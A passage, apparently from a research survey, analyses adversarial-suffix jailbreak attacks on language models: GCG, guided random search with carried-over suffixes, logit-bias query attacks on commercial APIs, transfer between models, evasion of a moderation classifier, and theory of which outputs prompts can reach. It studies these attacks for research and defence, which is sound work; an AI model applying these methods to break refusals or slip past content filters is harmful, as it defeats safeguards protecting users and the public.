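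The researchers compared GCG with other optimizers. In the experiments on other companies' models, they also compared it with the request alone and with a request that asked in plain words for a compliant opening. None of the baselines used a blind random suffix, so the results measure GCG's advantage over earlier search methods but not how much of its success blind sampling could have matched.

### What the AutoPrompt comparison isolates

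AutoPrompt is the most informative baseline because Zou and colleagues ran it with nearly the same setup as GCG. Both methods used the same target strings, loss and number of evaluations, with a 20-token suffix, $k = 256$, a batch of 512 and 500 steps. AutoPrompt was also given GCG's procedure for handling many requests. The difference was that AutoPrompt used each batch on one position, while GCG spread it over all 20.

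This could matter when few positions offer any improvement. Suppose, as an invented example, that only two of the 20 positions do at some point in the search, and that 5% of the shortlisted tokens at those two positions lower the loss. If AutoPrompt picks its position at random, it picks a useful one in 10% of iterations and tests swaps that cannot help in the other 90%. GCG spreads a batch of 512 candidates across all 20 positions, or about 26 at each. Since 0.5% of all its shortlisted swaps lower the loss, the chance that the batch includes at least one of them is $1 - 0.995^{512}$, or about 92%.

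If most positions offered an improvement, choosing one in advance would be much less of a disadvantage for AutoPrompt. This may be why the two methods performed similarly on requests to Vicuna but very differently on exact strings, where the search has to keep finding improvements for longer. Zou and colleagues did not measure how many positions offered an improvement at each stage, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

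The settings also cause AutoPrompt to test fewer distinct candidates than GCG, although both use a batch size of 512. AutoPrompt restricts each round to one position with a shortlist of 256 tokens, so its batch can contain at most 256 different swaps. GCG draws from 5,120 swaps, and on average about 487 of its 512 candidates are different. This difference may explain some of GCG's advantage, and a larger $k$ for AutoPrompt might have narrowed the gap without changing the algorithm.

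Mazeika and colleagues found that AutoPrompt's success rate was roughly half of GCG's on each of the three sizes of Llama 2. This confirms that GCG is the better search for this purpose. However, they had adapted AutoPrompt much as Zou and colleagues had, so the comparison does not show how the original would have performed.

### Loss and success over 500 iterations

When the goal was to make Vicuna output an exact string, GCG quickly found a suffix with a low loss and then made small improvements for the rest of the 500 iterations. When Zou and colleagues optimized one suffix on four models together, the loss fell steeply in the first half of the run and only slightly in the second.

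How many iterations an attack needs depends heavily on how the developer trained the model to refuse. Meade and colleagues ran GCG for 500 iterations on two groups of models. Developers had trained the first group, which included Vicuna, only on examples of good responses. For the second group, which included Llama 2's chat model, they had also used comparisons between better and worse responses. GCG reached high success rates on the first group within a few iterations, while on the second group success rates rose slowly and often stayed low. Before the attack, several models in the first group refused harmful requests almost as reliably as those in the second, so a test of refusals without the suffixes would have missed this difference.

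Results also vary a lot between runs, which averages don't show. Meade and colleagues optimized three suffixes on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, allowing up to 24 hours for each. Two of the three never produced a harmful response to any of the 25 requests used in the optimization. On average, the three suffixes raised the success rate by 4 percentage points, far below what Zou and colleagues reported for the smaller Llama 2. This may be partly because Meade and colleagues used a more varied set of requests, judged responses with a trained classifier, and limited responses to 64 tokens.

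GCG's random draws alone can make two runs from the same text end with different results. Cardoso and colleagues started GCG several times from the same text and compared how strongly the final texts activated the target feature. The gap between the best and worst run was typically 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. They concluded that GCG often gets stuck in local minima, meaning texts that no single swap improves even though better ones exist.

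Batch size affects GCG's results, as does the number of iterations. Li and colleagues ran plain GCG on Llama 2 for 500 iterations with two batch sizes. With 64 candidates per iteration, or 32,000 evaluations in all, a run took 7 minutes, the average loss was 0.350 and the success rate was 58.2%. With the original 512 candidates, eight times as many, a run took 49 minutes, the average loss was 0.247 and the success rate was 65.5%. Their success rate is an average of graded harmfulness scores, counting only the best response from ten suffixes for each request, so it is higher than a single-suffix rate would be.

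GCG's measured success rate is much lower when its budget is much smaller. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran GCG for 100 iterations with 64 candidates each, a total of 6,400 evaluations, on all 520 requests in their copy of AdvBench. One of the researchers read every response from Llama 2 and counted 4.2% as successes, while matching refusal phrases gave 6.7%. For the newer Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, the human-labeled rate was 5.0%. These figures do not establish that either model is fairly safe from GCG, because the attack used one-fortieth of the original budget and a shortlist of 64 tokens per position instead of 256.

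The 2023 percentages are for models that developers have long since replaced, but the algorithm still works on newer ones. For a 2026 revision of their paper, Li and colleagues ran plain GCG, at 32,000 evaluations per request, on five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026. The table gives the JailbreakBench results.

| Model | Average loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.350 | 58.2% |
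| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.639 | 64.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.485 | 80.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.981 | 47.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.312 | 77.9% |

The newest model, Qwen3.5, has one of the highest success rates, and the oldest, Llama 2, has one of the lowest, so these results show no sign that small open models have become harder to attack. The loss is a poor predictor of success across models. Llama 3.1 has almost twice the loss of Llama 2 but a higher success rate. All five models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

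### Why success on other models rose and then fell

Zou and colleagues also wanted suffixes that would work on models whose weights they did not have. They optimized two suffixes on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna. For a third, they added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each optimization used 25 requests, and they then tested the suffixes on 388 others. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded on five commercial models.

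| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Asking for a compliant opening | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The last row counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes, or all three joined together, worked, so it reflects up to four attempts per request. The figures for PaLM 2, a Google model, allow eight responses per attempt. The best results also differ between the paper's table and its text, with GPT-4 at 46.9% in the table and 53.6% in the text. Even so, the gap between the third row and the first two is large for every model except Claude 2. Zou and colleagues informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the published examples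 to stop working.

During the run on four models, the researchers also tracked how well the current suffix worked on models outside the run. Success on those models rose in the first half of the run, while the loss fell steeply, but declined in the second half, while the loss continued to fall slightly. Zou and colleagues saw this as a sign of possible overfitting, meaning that the suffix may have become so closely fitted to the source models, on which GCG measures the loss, that it worked less well on others.

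This outcome makes sense because GCG chooses each swap only by its effect on the source models. Early in a run, when the loss is high, some swaps may lower it for reasons that apply to many models, such as making a compliant reply fit the preceding text better. As those improvements run out, more of the remaining gains may depend on details of the source models' weights. A swap can then lower the source loss slightly, with no penalty for replacing a token that had made the suffix work on other models.

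The curve comes from a single run, however, so its decline in the second half could be due to chance. *AmpleGCG* (2024) provides better evidence. It reports that suffixes optimized on Llama 2 rarely worked on Vicuna, even though Vicuna is easier to attack directly. Collecting many suffixes from all stages of the optimization made attacks on other models succeed much more often. One possible explanation is that suffixes with higher losses sometimes generalize better, but a larger collection also gives the attacker more attempts, which alone would raise the success rate.

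*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a comparison that fits the overfitting account more closely. It studies attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while working on a task. The researchers optimized GCG suffixes on Qwen3-4B, some for a single task and some for many tasks together, and tried them on larger models. On Qwen3-4B itself, single-task suffixes had a higher success rate than multi-task suffixes, 61.3% against 47.5%. On Qwen3-32B, the order reversed, with 24.7% for single-task suffixes and 36.0% for multi-task suffixes, so the suffixes that fitted the source model best lost more of their effect on a related model. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from a different family, the rates were only 1.9% and 7.7%.

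Similarity between models may explain much of Zou and colleagues' success with GPT-3.5. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly an imitation of the model under attack. Zou and colleagues raised this possibility and cautioned that the low success rate for Claude 2 might reflect the lack of a similar imitation of Claude, not greater robustness.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the success on GPT-3.5 but saw little effect on GPT-4. On 13 open models, suffixes optimized on the same combinations of Vicuna and Guanaco had very uneven results. They worked to some extent on a few models whose developers had not used preference comparisons. The average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling, which was trained with such comparisons. Suffixes did not transfer reliably between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of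 Llama 2. Meade and colleagues do not rule out a suffix that works on all these models, but their results show that GCG seldom finds one, as might be expected of a search that measures its progress only on the source models.

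## Random search guided by log-probabilities, 2024

In April 2024, Andriushchenko and colleagues published an attack that needs only a model's output probabilities, whereas GCG needs its weights. The attack combines a handwritten prompt with a random search over the suffix and, for the harder models, a starting suffix reused from another request. They reported success on 100% of requests for most of the models they tried, but how much the search contributed varied widely between models. The attack is still a standard test. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), for example, uses it on seven open models to represent attacks that need log-probabilities but no gradients.

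### One step of the search

The attacker puts the request into the written prompt, adds a suffix of 25 tokens and picks a target token $t$, such as "Sure", for the first position of the reply. The score of a suffix $s$ is the log-probability of that token,

$$F(s)=\log p(t\mid \text{prompt},\,s).$$

Each iteration has three steps.

1. Choose a random place in the suffix and replace a few adjacent tokens there with random ones, which gives a new suffix $s'$.
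2. Run the model once and read off $F(s')$.
3. Keep $s'$ if $F(s')>F(s)$. Otherwise go back to $s$.

A run lasts up to 10,000 iterations, and the attacker may restart it up to 10 times. Each iteration takes one evaluation, so the limit is 100,000 evaluations per request, compared with 256,000 for GCG at its default settings. There are 799,975 ways to change one token in a 25-token suffix on Llama 2, and the 10,000 evaluations in a run equal about 1% of that number.

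In the earlier example of the model that refuses questions about cake, "Sure" has a probability of 0.02 with the current suffix, so the score is −3.91. If three random changes give probabilities of 0.015, 0.001 and 0.03, the search discards the first two and keeps the third, which raises the score to −3.51.

Unlike GCG, this search never accepts a change that worsens the score, so it can get stuck at a suffix that few random changes improve. Restarting gives it another chance to succeed.

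With a target as short as "Sure", the attacker needs the probability of only one token per evaluation, which matters a lot when each probability has to come from a company's API. The model may agree and then change the subject, but the written prompt reduces this risk because it already steers what follows the opening.

### From images to text

Rastrigin's 1963 method tries a random step from the current point and keeps it if the objective improves. Later work varied how the step is drawn. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce et al., 2019) applied the method to image classifiers. It recolors a square patch at a random position and keeps the change if the classifier's scores move toward a misclassification. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule, much as other optimizers reduce their step size.

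On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best recent attack with the same access. It could also beat attacks that used gradients. Some defenses against image attacks make the gradient uninformative, which doesn't affect a search that never computes one.

The 2019 paper also contains a convergence result for random search on a smooth function $g$, one whose gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$. With random steps of average zero and a size proportional to $\gamma/\sqrt{T}$,

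$$\min_{t\le T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla g(x_t)\| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\gamma\tilde C\sqrt{T}}\left(g(x_0)-\mathbb{E}\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2CL}{2}\right),$$

where $C$ and $\tilde C$ are constants that describe the distribution of the steps. The right-hand side shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so a hundred times as many steps lower the bound about tenfold. A search that never sees the gradient can thus still find a point where the gradient is close to zero, though that point need not be the best one. The result requires steps that can be as small as one likes, and even the square patches don't fully meet its assumptions. Token replacements have no small steps at all, so the case for using random search on text rests on experiments.

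The text attack kept the image attack's rule for accepting changes and its method of changing adjacent elements together. Changing adjacent pixels made sense for images because the classifiers under attack process a picture through filters that each cover a small patch. That reason doesn't apply to a language model's tokens.

### What the prompt, the search and the starting suffix contributed

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested 50 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. They also reported results with parts of the attack left out. The table gives success rates in percent.

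| Model | Written prompt only | Prompt and search | Prompt, search and carried-over suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 7B | 20 | 84 | 100 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | – | 96 |

The search made the largest difference on Llama 3, where it raised the attack's successes from 0 to 50 out of 50 requests. On Llama 2, it succeeded on half of the requests (the paper's table gives 50% and its text 48%, a difference of one request). On Gemma, the prompt alone succeeded on 10 requests, the search on another 32, and the carried-over suffix on the last 8. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the written prompt succeeded on every request, so the search was not needed. A 100% success rate for the whole attack therefore does not measure how much the search contributed.

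The "written prompt only" column gives results for a prompt that the researchers designed to get past refusals and, for some models, adapted to the target. It therefore doesn't measure how often blind random suffixes work. The 28% for GPT-4 Turbo measures how well a person can write such a prompt, and the 0% for Llama 2 means only that this particular prompt failed.

The difference between the first and second columns also doesn't isolate the value of building on earlier improvements, because the search gets thousands of evaluations and the prompt on its own gets none. A control that separated the two would try 10,000 blind random suffixes on the same prompt, score each one and submit the one with the highest log-probability. The gain would come from the number of draws if this control matched the search, and from keeping good changes and adding to them if it did much worse.

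Andriushchenko and colleagues use the term self-transfer for running the search on an easy request first, then starting the search for a harder request from the resulting suffix. On Llama 2, this doubled the success rate with the same algorithm and prompt. Self-transfer can only help if part of a suffix's effect is independent of the request, which fits Zou and colleagues' finding that a single suffix could work on many requests. It also makes search budgets harder to compare, because the evaluations that produced the first suffix benefit every later request but may not be counted for any of them.

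Chao and colleagues included the attack, with its carried-over suffix, among the baselines for JailbreakBench, using Llama-3-70B as the judge. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reprints the results. The attack succeeded on 89% of behaviors on Vicuna, 90% on Llama 2, 93% on GPT-3.5 and 78% on GPT-4, compared with 80%, 3%, 47% and 4% for GCG. On GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, GCG could only reuse suffixes found on an open model. GCG had full access to Llama 2, but the 87-point gap there doesn't reflect the search algorithms alone, because random search started with a written prompt and the carried-over suffix, while GCG started from the bare request.

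The lower figures on this benchmark are also a reason to be careful with the perfect scores. Different requests and a different judge probably explain much of the drop, but the number of attempts also matters. If a judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed responses and checks the result of each of ten restarts, a request on which all ten fail still has a 40% chance of counting as a success. Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts alone reversed the ranking of two other attacks, and they recommend comparing attacks only on equal numbers of responses.

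### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues had released the model R2D2 together with HarmBench. During training, they repeatedly attacked it with GCG and taught it to refuse the resulting prompts. Attacking R2D2 with guided random search therefore tests whether this method finds the same kind of weakness as GCG or a different one.

Andriushchenko and colleagues succeeded on four requests (8%) with the usual written prompt, and on six (12%) when they added the search. A different prompt, which placed examples before the request, succeeded on 90% of requests without the search and 100% with it.

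R2D2's training seems to have worked well against optimized suffixes, including ones from an algorithm not used in training, but it offered little protection against a change of wording. On the usual prompt, thousands of evaluations increased the number of successful requests by two out of 50, which is a counterexample to the idea that enough random search will defeat any model. A working suffix may still exist, since the search may have started too far from one.

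### Searching through a company's API

Two other search attacks on commercial models were published in February 2024, *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues) and *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues). Both kept GCG's full target string, which made a suffix much harder to score than it is with a single target token.

OpenAI's API at the time returned log-probabilities only for the five likeliest next tokens. When a model is about to refuse, a compliant opening is rarely among them. But users could also add a bias $b$ to the logit of any token, which is the raw score that the model turns into a probability. A large enough bias moved the target token into the top five, with a distorted probability $p'$. The bias multiplies the token's weight by $e^b$ and leaves the others alone, so the true probability is

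$$p=\frac{p'}{e^{b}(1-p')+p'} .$$

If a bias of 10 raises a token to a probability of 0.5, its true probability is about 0.000045.

This recovered the feedback that a search needs but took many queries. With two queries per token, a target of 18 tokens and 32 candidates per step, one step takes 1,152 queries. Sitawarin and colleagues allowed 25,000 queries per request, which would have been enough for only 21 steps. They saved queries by dropping a candidate as soon as the model's most likely token differed from the target. Hayase and colleagues dropped a candidate once its loss was too high, which reduced the total number of queries by about 30%.

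Both groups further reduced the number of queries by using an open model as a stand-in for the target. In PAL, the attack of Sitawarin and colleagues, gradients and a provisional loss from Vicuna narrow 128 candidates to 32. The attack sends only those 32 to the target model and keeps the one with the lowest loss there. A simpler version, RAL, has no stand-in and draws the candidate changes at random. On 50 AdvBench requests, with people judging the responses, PAL succeeded against Llama 2 on 48% and RAL on 26%. Against two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, PAL succeeded on 84% and 74%.

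The model often complied without producing the target string. It repeated the string word for word in only six of the 37 successful attacks on the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the others, it opened with a slightly different phrase or went straight to the content. The long target string was a useful measure of progress even when the model never wrote it, which helps to explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues could target a single token instead.

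### How much the gradient is worth

Sitawarin and colleagues also removed the gradients from an attack on a model whose weights they had. The attack was GCG++, a version of GCG that they had improved in several ways. After 1,000 steps on Llama 2, GCG++ made the model produce the exact target opening for 94% of requests. The rate was 78% when the attack drew replacement tokens at random instead of from a shortlist based on gradients. The original GCG, which uses gradients, reached 56%.

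Most of the difference between the 78% rate for random replacements and the 56% rate for the original GCG comes from GCG's target. Llama 2 is much more likely to begin its replies with a space token, which the original target did not allow for. Correcting the target raised GCG's rate from 56% to 76%. The gap between 94% and 78% is a better estimate of what the gradient contributes, though the loss function may account for part of it.

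Hayase and colleagues compared the methods by the number of evaluations needed to make Vicuna reproduce exact harmful strings. Their version of GCG first tries one replacement at every position in the suffix, then focuses on the position where this reduced the loss most. AutoPrompt chooses a position without testing them first. With gradients, the new version needed about half as many evaluations as GCG. Without gradients, it outperformed GCG by about 30%. Removing the gradient therefore raised the number of evaluations by roughly half, but the better choice of positions more than offset the increase.

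These results show that the search can work without the gradient, but using it reduces the number of evaluations needed. The size of that reduction depends on the budget. At 25,000 queries on Llama 2, random candidates succeeded about half as often as candidates chosen with the help of a stand-in model. With 512 candidates in each of 1,000 steps, about 20 times as many evaluations, random candidates came much closer to the gradient version. Success was measured differently in the two experiments, so the comparison is rough.

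The feedback doesn't have to be a log-probability either. Hayase and colleagues attacked OpenAI's content moderation service, a classifier that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harmful text. They searched for a suffix that lowered the sum of the scores, without using gradients or a stand-in model. After 2,000 requests, they had a single 20-token suffix that kept 99.2% of 554 new harmful strings from being flagged. About a third of the strings in the full collection had escaped the classifier without any suffix, so the gain was large but smaller than the 99.2% figure suggests.

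### Starting points and convergence curves

Guided random search keeps only changes that improve the score, so the score never falls, apart from measurement noise. It rises in jumps that become rarer as the search continues. If a share $q$ of the possible changes would improve the current suffix, finding the next improvement takes $1/q$ evaluations on average. $q$ might fall from one in 20 early on to one in 2,000 near the end, in which case each improvement would take 100 times as many evaluations.

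Success rates over a set of requests also flatten because the search solves the easy requests first, so the remaining ones are harder than average. Sitawarin and colleagues found that GCG++ solved half of the requests in about 100 steps, 80% in 500 and 94% in 1,000. The original GCG took about 400 steps to solve half. Hayase and colleagues, spending up to 10 cents per string, made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduce 79.6% of 574 harmful strings exactly. Raising the limit to 20 cents added 6.4 percentage points.

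The starting suffix has a large effect on these curves. In the plots by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the search reached a high log-probability in fewer iterations when it started from a carried-over suffix. In the experiment on harmful strings, Hayase and colleagues started from copies of the string they wanted the model to produce, and 28% of the strings needed no search because the model tends to continue a repetition. When they reran the search for the first 20 strings from random starting suffixes, it succeeded on two, which shows how little a small budget can achieve from a poor start.

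The length of the suffix limited the search as well. The search succeeded on 97.9% of strings of up to 20 tokens, which fit inside the 20-token prompt, but much less often on longer ones. When the prompt was doubled to 40 tokens, the search succeeded on all 39 longer strings that had failed, at an average cost of 41 cents each. The longer prompt had room for a full copy of the string at the start and also gave the search more tokens to change, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two mattered.

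Hayase and colleagues point out that in attacks on images, the starting point barely affects the final success rate, and repeated runs with different random seeds usually differ by a few percentage points. The Square Attack was more efficient from a good starting point but still worked from a poor one. For text, however, the starting point can decide whether the attack succeeds at all, which they take as a sign that token searches are still weak.

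### Noisy probabilities

A model that the attacker runs normally gives nearly the same probabilities each time for the same input, but commercial APIs are less consistent. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's log-probabilities varied when they repeated a request, even at a temperature of zero. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's log-probabilities fluctuated over two weeks of requests containing a single letter. One cause is that successive requests may run on different processors, whose rounding errors differ. Sitawarin and colleagues observed that responses varied less when the most likely token was much more probable than the second.

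Noise matters when it is as large as the improvements being measured. Hayase and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times and found that the loss on an eight-token target had a standard deviation of 0.068. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, the difference between two measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.096. A change that truly improves the log-probability by 0.05 will then appear to lower it about 30% of the time, while an improvement of 0.5 will almost never appear as a decrease.

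A lucky measurement does more lasting damage. Suppose the search tests 1,000 changes that make no difference. The luckiest will appear to be about 0.22 better than it is. If the search stores that score as the one to beat, it will reject a true improvement of 0.1 about 96% of the time. Noise can thus stop a search that still has improvements to find, especially late in a run, when most improvements are small.

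Noise had little effect in the experiments of Hayase and colleagues. Their algorithm keeps a list of the best suffixes so far, and the best and worst on the list usually differed by at least 3, more than 40 times the standard deviation of the noise. They chose not to correct for the noise, but noted that the gap could narrow when the search was making little progress.

### The API change of March 2024

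The bias method worked until March 3, 2024, when OpenAI changed its API. A user reported on the company's developer forum, in *Logit_bias does not work now*, that the bias still influenced which token the model picked but no longer altered the returned log-probabilities. The attacks of Hayase and colleagues and of Sitawarin and colleagues depended on those altered values. Hayase and colleagues wrote that their technique was obsolete for OpenAI's models, and that the slower alternative still available in May 2024 would make the attack far more expensive.

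OpenAI made the change to protect its models from theft, not from jailbreaks. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues had used the same feature to recover complete lists of logits in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). A model computes its logits by multiplying an internal vector of $h$ numbers by a fixed matrix, so all its lists of logits lie in a space of $h$ dimensions. Collecting somewhat more than $h$ lists reveals $h$, and further calculation recovers the matrix up to a linear transformation. For two of OpenAI's small models, the queries cost less than $20. According to the researchers' post about the paper (2024), Google and OpenAI both responded by limiting the combined use of biases and log-probabilities, which made the theft more expensive but not impossible.

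The single-token search of Andriushchenko and colleagues was less exposed, because it reads log-probabilities without altering them. However, if the target token is not on the list that the API returns, the search cannot tell which suffixes are better. A written prompt that makes a compliant opening more likely helps put the token on the list. The list had also grown by then from the top five tokens to the top 20, as a contributor noted in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, another thread on the forum.

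Sitawarin and colleagues name APIs that offer neither log-probabilities nor biases, such as Anthropic's in early 2024, as the main limitation of their attack. They suggest scoring the text of the reply instead, which gives coarser feedback. Andriushchenko and colleagues could not run the search on Claude models because the API withheld log-probabilities. Instead, they reused attacks developed on other models or used an option in Anthropic's API to write a compliant opening for the model's reply, and they reported success on every request.

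## Why a discrete space can be searched one token at a time

Llama 2 has about 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, yet GCG and guided random search often find one that works within a few hundred thousand evaluations. An idealized mathematical model shows how this is possible, though its figures are not estimates for real attacks.

### A worked model

Suppose a suffix has 20 positions, and 1% of the vocabulary (320 of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens) helps the attacker at each one, regardless of the rest of the suffix. Assume also that the attack succeeds once at least 10 positions hold a helpful token, and that the attacker can see how many do.

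In a blind draw, each position has a 1% chance of being helped, independently of the others. The chance of success is

$$\sum_{j=10}^{20}\binom{20}{j}\,0.01^{\,j}\;0.99^{\,20-j}\;\approx\;1.7\times10^{-15}.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the first term. There are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 positions are helped, and each has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ × 0.904. The average wait is $1/p$, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ draws. At a thousand evaluations per second, that would take almost 19,000 years.

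Now let the attacker start from a suffix with no helped positions. Each evaluation puts a random token in a random position, and the attacker keeps the change if the count rises. When $j$ positions are already helped, the change improves the suffix if it lands on one of the other $20-j$ positions and the new token is helpful. The probability is

$$\frac{20-j}{20}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{20-j}{2000},$$

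so the next improvement takes $2000/(20-j)$ evaluations on average. Adding the waits for the first ten improvements gives

$$2000\left(\frac1{20}+\frac1{19}+\dots+\frac1{11}\right)\approx 2000\times0.669\approx 1{,}340 .$$

In the sequential search, the first improvement takes 100 evaluations on average and the tenth takes 182. These waiting times add because the search gets positions right one after another, while a blind draw has to get ten right at the same time, so its small probabilities multiply. If only 0.5% of tokens helped, the sequential search would take twice as long and blind sampling nearly a thousand times as long.

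The size of the gap depends on how many helped positions the attack needs.

| Helped positions needed | Average number of blind draws | Average evaluations, one token at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 320 |
| 5 | 730,000 | 560 |
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 1,340 |

When one helpful token is enough, random sampling is faster than sequential search because each draw tries 20 new tokens instead of one. Random suffixes could therefore work quite well against a model that is already close to complying, yet be hopeless against one that is far from it.

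### The same model without partial feedback

If the attacker can see only whether the attack succeeded, a search that keeps only visible improvements never leaves its starting point. The same suffixes still work, but no single swap can take a suffix from zero helped positions to ten.

The attacker could instead accept every change and wander through the space. Finding a working suffix this way takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ evaluations on average, twice as many as blind sampling. In the long run, both methods visit working suffixes equally often. But neighboring suffixes are similar, so the wandering search visits working ones in clumps of about two, and the gaps between clumps are twice as long as those between successes in blind sampling.

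In an intermediate case, the attacker can see the count only once it reaches some threshold. If the threshold is three helped positions, the attacker can draw random suffixes until one reaches three, which takes about 1,000 draws, and then finish with about 1,000 single-token changes. If the threshold is five, the random phase takes 730,000 draws. This may partly explain why Andriushchenko and colleagues gained so much from starting with a suffix that had worked on another request, since a good starting suffix can put the search where small changes already affect the score.

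Feedback can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A blind draw succeeds about once in 2⁴⁹ attempts, so the attacker needs roughly 49 bits of information about which tokens help. If the attacker can see whether a change improved the suffix, each change tried gives 0.05 to 0.08 bits, or about 85 bits over the whole search. If the attacker can see only full success, a blind draw gives about 10⁻¹³ bits.

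Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply a similar calculation to real models. They argue that an attack allowed to fail with probability $\varepsilon$ needs at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)/I$ queries, where $I$ is the most information one reply can give about the property the attacker wants to learn. This bound can't hold in general, because if one reply settled a yes-or-no question with even odds, $I$ would be one bit and one query would be enough for any $\varepsilon$.

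One study tested seven models with three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, extraction of hidden instructions and recovery of deleted training text. Attacks that adapted to the replies needed about a thousand queries with access to only the answer, and about a hundred with access to logits as well. The tests combined GCG's token search with a method that rewrites the prompt in ordinary language, so the tenfold difference does not measure token search alone.

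Since the two versions of the worked model have the same working suffixes, the difference between 1,340 evaluations and 10¹⁵ comes entirely from feedback. Any attack needs a working suffix to exist, and blind sampling also needs working suffixes to be common. Sequential search can succeed even when they are extremely rare, if a path of small changes leads to one and the score improves along the way. Theorems about language models usually address only one of these conditions.

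### Whether a working suffix exists

The broadest existence result is about vectors, not tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can produce essentially any output if the attacker can choose any input vectors. Each block of a typical transformer normalizes its input $x$, applies a function $f$ and adds the result to $x$:

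$$g(x)=f(\mathrm{LN}(x))+x .$$

Normalization keeps $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ within a fixed range, so $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ is bounded. To get a chosen output $y$, the attacker needs an $x$ that satisfies $x=y-f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$. The right-hand side is continuous and maps a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem some $x$ in the ball satisfies the equation. The same argument applies to every block, so the whole stack can also produce any chosen output.

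To demonstrate the theorem, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decodes to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, which can't have been in its training data. But the theorem assumes that the attacker controls the vector at every position and reads all the outputs at once. A suffix attacker can choose only among the vocabulary's embeddings, and the model writes its reply one token at a time. They point out that their theorems don't directly cover such attacks, and that even when a suitable input exists, finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation.

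A suffix of 20 real tokens cannot elicit every possible reply. With greedy decoding and a fixed request, each suffix leads to one reply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ such suffixes but 32,000²¹ strings of 21 tokens, so the suffixes cannot produce most strings of that length. This limit offers little protection against harmful answers, because an attacker can usually accept any of a vast number of compliant replies.

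*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) gives an idea of how much the restriction to tokens limits the search for a suffix. In a harmless task, the suffix had to make a small model answer in German. The researchers replaced 20 suffix tokens with 20 freely adjustable vectors, optimized for the same internal target as a GCG-style token search. The vectors succeeded on 29 of 30 prompts for Gemma 2 2B and 28 of 30 for Qwen3 1.7B, and the researchers concluded that the search over tokens had been limiting the method. The experiment doesn't show whether the token search missed an equally good suffix or no such suffix exists.

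#### Which outputs short prompts can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, studied real tokens directly. They call an output reachable if some prompt of at most $k$ tokens makes the model produce it under greedy decoding. Their theorem covers one self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which positions exchange information. For a desired output $Y^*$, they take the output that the layer would give from the fixed text alone, and split off the part at right angles to $Y^*$. The attacker's tokens have to cancel this part, and each can contribute only a limited amount. At position $i$, the desired output is unreachable if

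$$\big\|Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp}\big\| > k\,\gamma_i ,$$

where the left side is the size of the part to be canceled and $\gamma_i$ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the maximum length of the token embeddings. The bound rises in proportion to $k$, so longer prompts rule out fewer outputs.

The theorem can prove that an output is unreachable but never that it is reachable. It also treats the attacker's input as arbitrary vectors of limited length. A real model has dozens of attention layers with other computations between them, so a bound for one layer does not determine which replies the whole model can give.

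Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of up to 10 tokens that, when placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a model produce a chosen next token. Each successful search proves that such a prompt exists. They used a simple greedy method for prompts of up to three tokens and GCG for longer ones, and they tested Llama 7B and two sizes of Falcon, another open model family.

- The token that really came next in the passage was reachable in at least 97% of cases.
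- Each of the 75 tokens that the model considered most likely was reachable at least 85% of the time.
- Tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary were reachable in 46% of cases on Falcon 7B.

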